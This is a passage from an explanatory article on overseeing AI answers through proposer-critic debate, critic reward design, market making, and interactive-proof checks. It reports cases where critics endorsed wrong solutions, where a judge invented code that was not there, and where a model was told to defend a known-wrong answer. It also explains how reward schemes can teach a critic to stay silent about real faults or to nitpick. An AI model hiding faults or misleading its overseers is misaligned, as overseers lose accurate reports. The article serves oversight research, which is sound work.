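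However, a faulty argument can still reach a true answer. *When does debate help a weak judge* describes trial debates about math problems in which models reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. The judge could therefore learn little about the answer from seeing a step refuted. For their main experiments, the researchers chose tasks where the judge rules on a whole program or grid.

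### The proposer-critic experiments

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competition programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output for a new one. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and a weaker model, the judge, labeled the proposer's solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone.

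The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts.

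| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Wrong solutions the critic endorsed | Right solutions the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 27% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 53% | 4% |
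| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 37% | 16% |

The three pairings that improved did so mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3% of all solutions after consultancy and 8.3% after debate, and it rarely rejected a correct one in either case.

Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage can't explain why only three pairings gained. In those three, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge classified solutions about equally well. According to a Claude Opus model that reviewed transcripts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but 31% after debate. The judges in the successful pairings kept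 checking at least 91% of the time. No person verified these ratings, but reviewer error alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and accepted it. When a critic explained the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total can't be below 5, and rejected the program. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrote a table that said the program had a special case for n = 0, which wasn't in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

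Telling a judge to be skeptical does not replace a critic. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge was told to construct its own tests, and it sometimes invented a bug in a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. Removing those instructions improved its verdicts after consultancy and cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. Using the stronger Qwen model as judge, with the original instructions, cut the gain to 3.3 points because that judge needed less help.

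Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Opus pair, using only the opening statement cost about half as much as the full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a single independent critique as a cheaper way to label answers, though later rounds might still matter in training. With five pairings, they can't fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from the effect of general capability.

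### Can a copy criticize an error it shares?

The critics rejected between 47% and 78% of the wrong solutions, even though a copy of the same model had written them. That is encouraging, but a critic can classify answers much better than the judge overall and still miss every error that both copies make. In the 1,000-question example, one copy makes about 208 errors, and a second copy would avoid 47 of them. A critic that objected to exactly those 47 would have a macro-F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for a judge who accepts everything. It would outperform the judge on this test but accept all 161 shared errors. Developers should measure the critic's advantage separately on answers that the copies agree on.

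Whether the critic has an advantage there depends on where the error comes from. Suppose a shop raises the price of a £200 coat by 25% and later cuts it by 25%, and a customer asks whether it is now cheaper than the same coat at £195 elsewhere. Both copies reason that the two changes cancel out, leaving the price at £200, and answer no. The developer shows a third copy only the step about the two changes. That copy multiplies 200 by 1.25 and then by 0.75, gets £187.50, and reports the error. The judge can repeat the multiplication. A strong model would rarely make this mistake, but similar mistakes can go unnoticed in long arguments.

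Showing a critic the step alone may matter a great deal. In at least 85% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong solution, it had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution within it. One critic in a trial math debate confirmed the arithmetic behind an answer of 300 and called the derivation sound, but the proposer had misread the question. Critics in the experiments always saw the whole solution, so the experiments didn't measure how many of these errors a critic would catch if shown one step at a time.

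A false fact that the model has learned is much harder to catch. Suppose a regulator lowered the maximum daily dose of a medicine from 4 grams to 3, and the model knows only the old limit. Both copies say that 3.5 grams a day is allowed, and a third copy that sees only the statement "the limit is 4 grams" confirms it. The critic has no advantage over a judge who also knows only the old limit, and it does worse than a judge who has the current leaflet. It can still help by naming the premise the answer depends on, so the judge knows what to look up.

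The study's rates can be used to estimate roughly how a critic would change the result in the 1,000-question example. The estimate assumes that the judge adopts the critic's verdict on every agreed answer, and that the critic catches the 47 easier errors first, so that only its remaining catches count as shared errors. Accepting agreed answers gives 821 true answers. A critic with Gemini's rates would raise that to about 926, and one with Opus's rates to about 854. The weakest Qwen critic would lower it to 782 because it rejects so many correct answers. These figures are probably optimistic for learned falsehoods, since a wrong program or grid contains the evidence that it is wrong.

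### Rewarding a critic

A critic that earns points only for objections will object to everything. Suppose instead that it earns 1 for a real fault, loses c for an invented one and gets 0 for staying silent. If it thinks the chance of a real fault is p, it expects to earn p − (1 − p)c by objecting, so it should object when

p > c / (1 + c).

When the penalty c is 1, the critic objects if it estimates that a fault is more likely than not. With a lower penalty, it objects at lower probabilities. But about 18% of the agreed answers in the example are false, and if the critic can't distinguish these from the true ones, adjusting the penalty won't help it do so. It would object to every agreed answer if c were below about 0.22 and to none if c were higher.

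The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell real faults from invented ones. If a judge decides, the critic learns to please the judge. Elasky and colleagues told their critics in the prompt that they would win by being right about the solution, whether they agreed or disagreed with it, but didn't train on this rule. Suppose a developer did, and treated the judge's verdict as correct. Suppose also that the judge accepts 95% of the answers that both models endorse and upholds 80% of valid objections. A critic that had found a real fault would then get an average reward of 0.95 for endorsing the answer and 0.8 for reporting the fault, so training would teach it to keep quiet. Rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejects an answer teaches it to nitpick instead, as happened in the debate-training experiments with Gemini.

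A better approach is to reward the critic only on audited questions, where the developer has established the answer in some other way, and to keep it from knowing which questions those are. The critic then gains nothing by staying silent about a fault it has found or by inventing one. But the developer's answers have to be reliable. Elasky and colleagues found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark, including tests that rejected valid programs. On such a task, a critic could be rewarded for correctly predicting that a valid program would fail a faulty test.

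The researchers also recommend rewarding objections that the judge can test, such as an input on which a program fails. Running the program on that input shows whether the objection is correct. Without such a test, a critic may persist even after a clear correction. An Opus critic worked out the right answer to a grid puzzle but misread a 6 in the proposer's identical answer as a 7. It repeated that the digit was a 7 after the proposer had quoted the row back to it.

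### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes rewarding one model for arguments that change another model's prediction. The predicting model, called the market, predicts how likely a person will think an answer is after hearing all the arguments. The other model, the adversary, gives an argument, and the market updates its prediction. The adversary's reward is the size of that change, in either direction. The process stops when no further argument from the adversary would move the prediction. The person then gives a final verdict, which determines the market's score.

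Suppose the market gives "yes" 95% on the lease question. An adversary that finds page 280 can earn a large reward by quoting it, whatever it believed before, and it doesn't have to defend "no" from the start. If "yes" were true and the person would keep believing it, a weak objection would earn little. Misleading arguments also earn less than in an ordinary debate, provided that the market correctly predicts their refutation. The market's probability is a forecast of the person's final belief, so a trick that the person will later see through shouldn't change it much.

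When the adversary stops arguing, this shows at most that it can't find an argument that would change the market's forecast of this person's verdict. If it has overlooked page 280, the forecast stays at 95% and the process ends. The process can also end there if the market correctly predicts that the person would dismiss a sound objection. A lack of further arguments is good evidence for an answer only if the adversary would have found any fault in it and the person would have recognized that fault. Copies that share a false belief can stop arguing immediately.

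### Accepting an answer only on passed checks

A check can expose a false answer even when no model doubts it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which a person questions a single model and accepts its answer only after enough checks pass. The model can explain itself at length, but its explanations don't count toward acceptance.

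Each check needs a known limit, q, on the chance that a false answer passes when the person carries out the check correctly. Let c be the lowest chance that they do so. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so the limit on a false answer passing becomes

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the answer when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false answer. For δ = 5%, the score has to reach 20. The person rejects the answer if any check fails or if the rounds run out first.

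Checking a matrix product is one example of how to find a value for q. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of work. Suppose the model claims that A × B = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and C has rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The 9 should be an 8. The person picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. For t = (1, 1), the two answers are (8, 18) and (8, 19), so C fails the check. It also fails for (0, 1) but passes for (0, 0) and (1, 0). For any wrong product of any size, at least half of the possible columns expose the error, so q is ½.

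The next table gives the limits after k such checks. The last column assumes that the model always supplies what the check requires.

| Checks (k) | False answer passes all, perfect checking | False answer passes all, 90% reliable checking | True answer passes all, 90% reliable checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 55% | at least 90% |
| 5 | at most 3.1% | at most 5.0% | at least 59% |
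| 10 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.25% | at least 35% |
| 20 | at most 0.0001% | at most 0.0006% | at least 12% |

More checks also give a true answer more chances to fail by mistake, so the person has to be very reliable. In an example by Zhang and colleagues where the person is correct about 99% of the time, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of true answers. They assumed this level of reliability and haven't tested it on people.

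The limits can be multiplied if q̄ holds for each check whatever happened in the earlier ones, even if the checks aren't independent. A freshly drawn random column meets this condition because it doesn't depend on the earlier columns and the matrices stay fixed. Asking more copies whether the answer is right doesn't meet it. In the 1,000-question example, a second copy repeats 77% of the first copy's errors, and a third repeats 88% of the errors that the first two share.

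The limit on false acceptance applies to any strategy the model follows, including sincerely defending a mistake. If every question in the example allowed such checks, a δ of 5% would let through at most about eight of the 161 shared errors, without requiring the copies to disagree.

Questioning without prescribed checks gives no such guarantee. In simulations reported by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science. Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (15%) unchanged. When Sonnet was instructed to defend an answer it had been told was wrong, Haiku accepted only 6% to 9%. Sonnet's honest mistakes were probably on harder questions, and the sample was small, but Haiku's questions clearly did not safeguard against sincere errors. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong first answers and 25%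 of correct ones.

### Which questions allow such checks

The protocol needs a question with a definite true or false answer and a check for which somebody can justify an estimate of the chance that it misses an error. Exact calculations often qualify, as do formal proofs that a computer can verify. Questions of taste or contested judgment don't qualify, and neither do questions whose evidence is unavailable.

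A complete list of requirements can also work, but the checks may be weak. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no two talks share a room at the same time. If only one is violated, checking one requirement at random misses the violation 99% of the time. Even if checking is 90% reliable, reaching a δ of 5% would take 332 passed checks, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Random checks of the lease have the same weakness, since only page 280 exposes the error.

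Structure in the source can make a single error easier to detect. One case is the robust tasks of Chen and colleagues, where a few wrong judgments don't change the result. Chen and colleagues also consider sources that are low-degree polynomials, expressions with only small powers. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a small change to the source shows up nearly everywhere, and the verifier needs to consult the source only once. Any database can be converted into this form, but the verifier needs reliable access to the converted version. The answer must also follow from the data by a fixed computation, which is rarely true of a legal question.

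The guarantee covers only the claim that the person checks. If the leaflet still gives the old limit of 4 grams, checking the model's answer against it will confirm the mistake. The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed answer. If a model could revise a rejected answer and try again, a false answer would be more likely to get through. With 20 false versions, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted is 64%.
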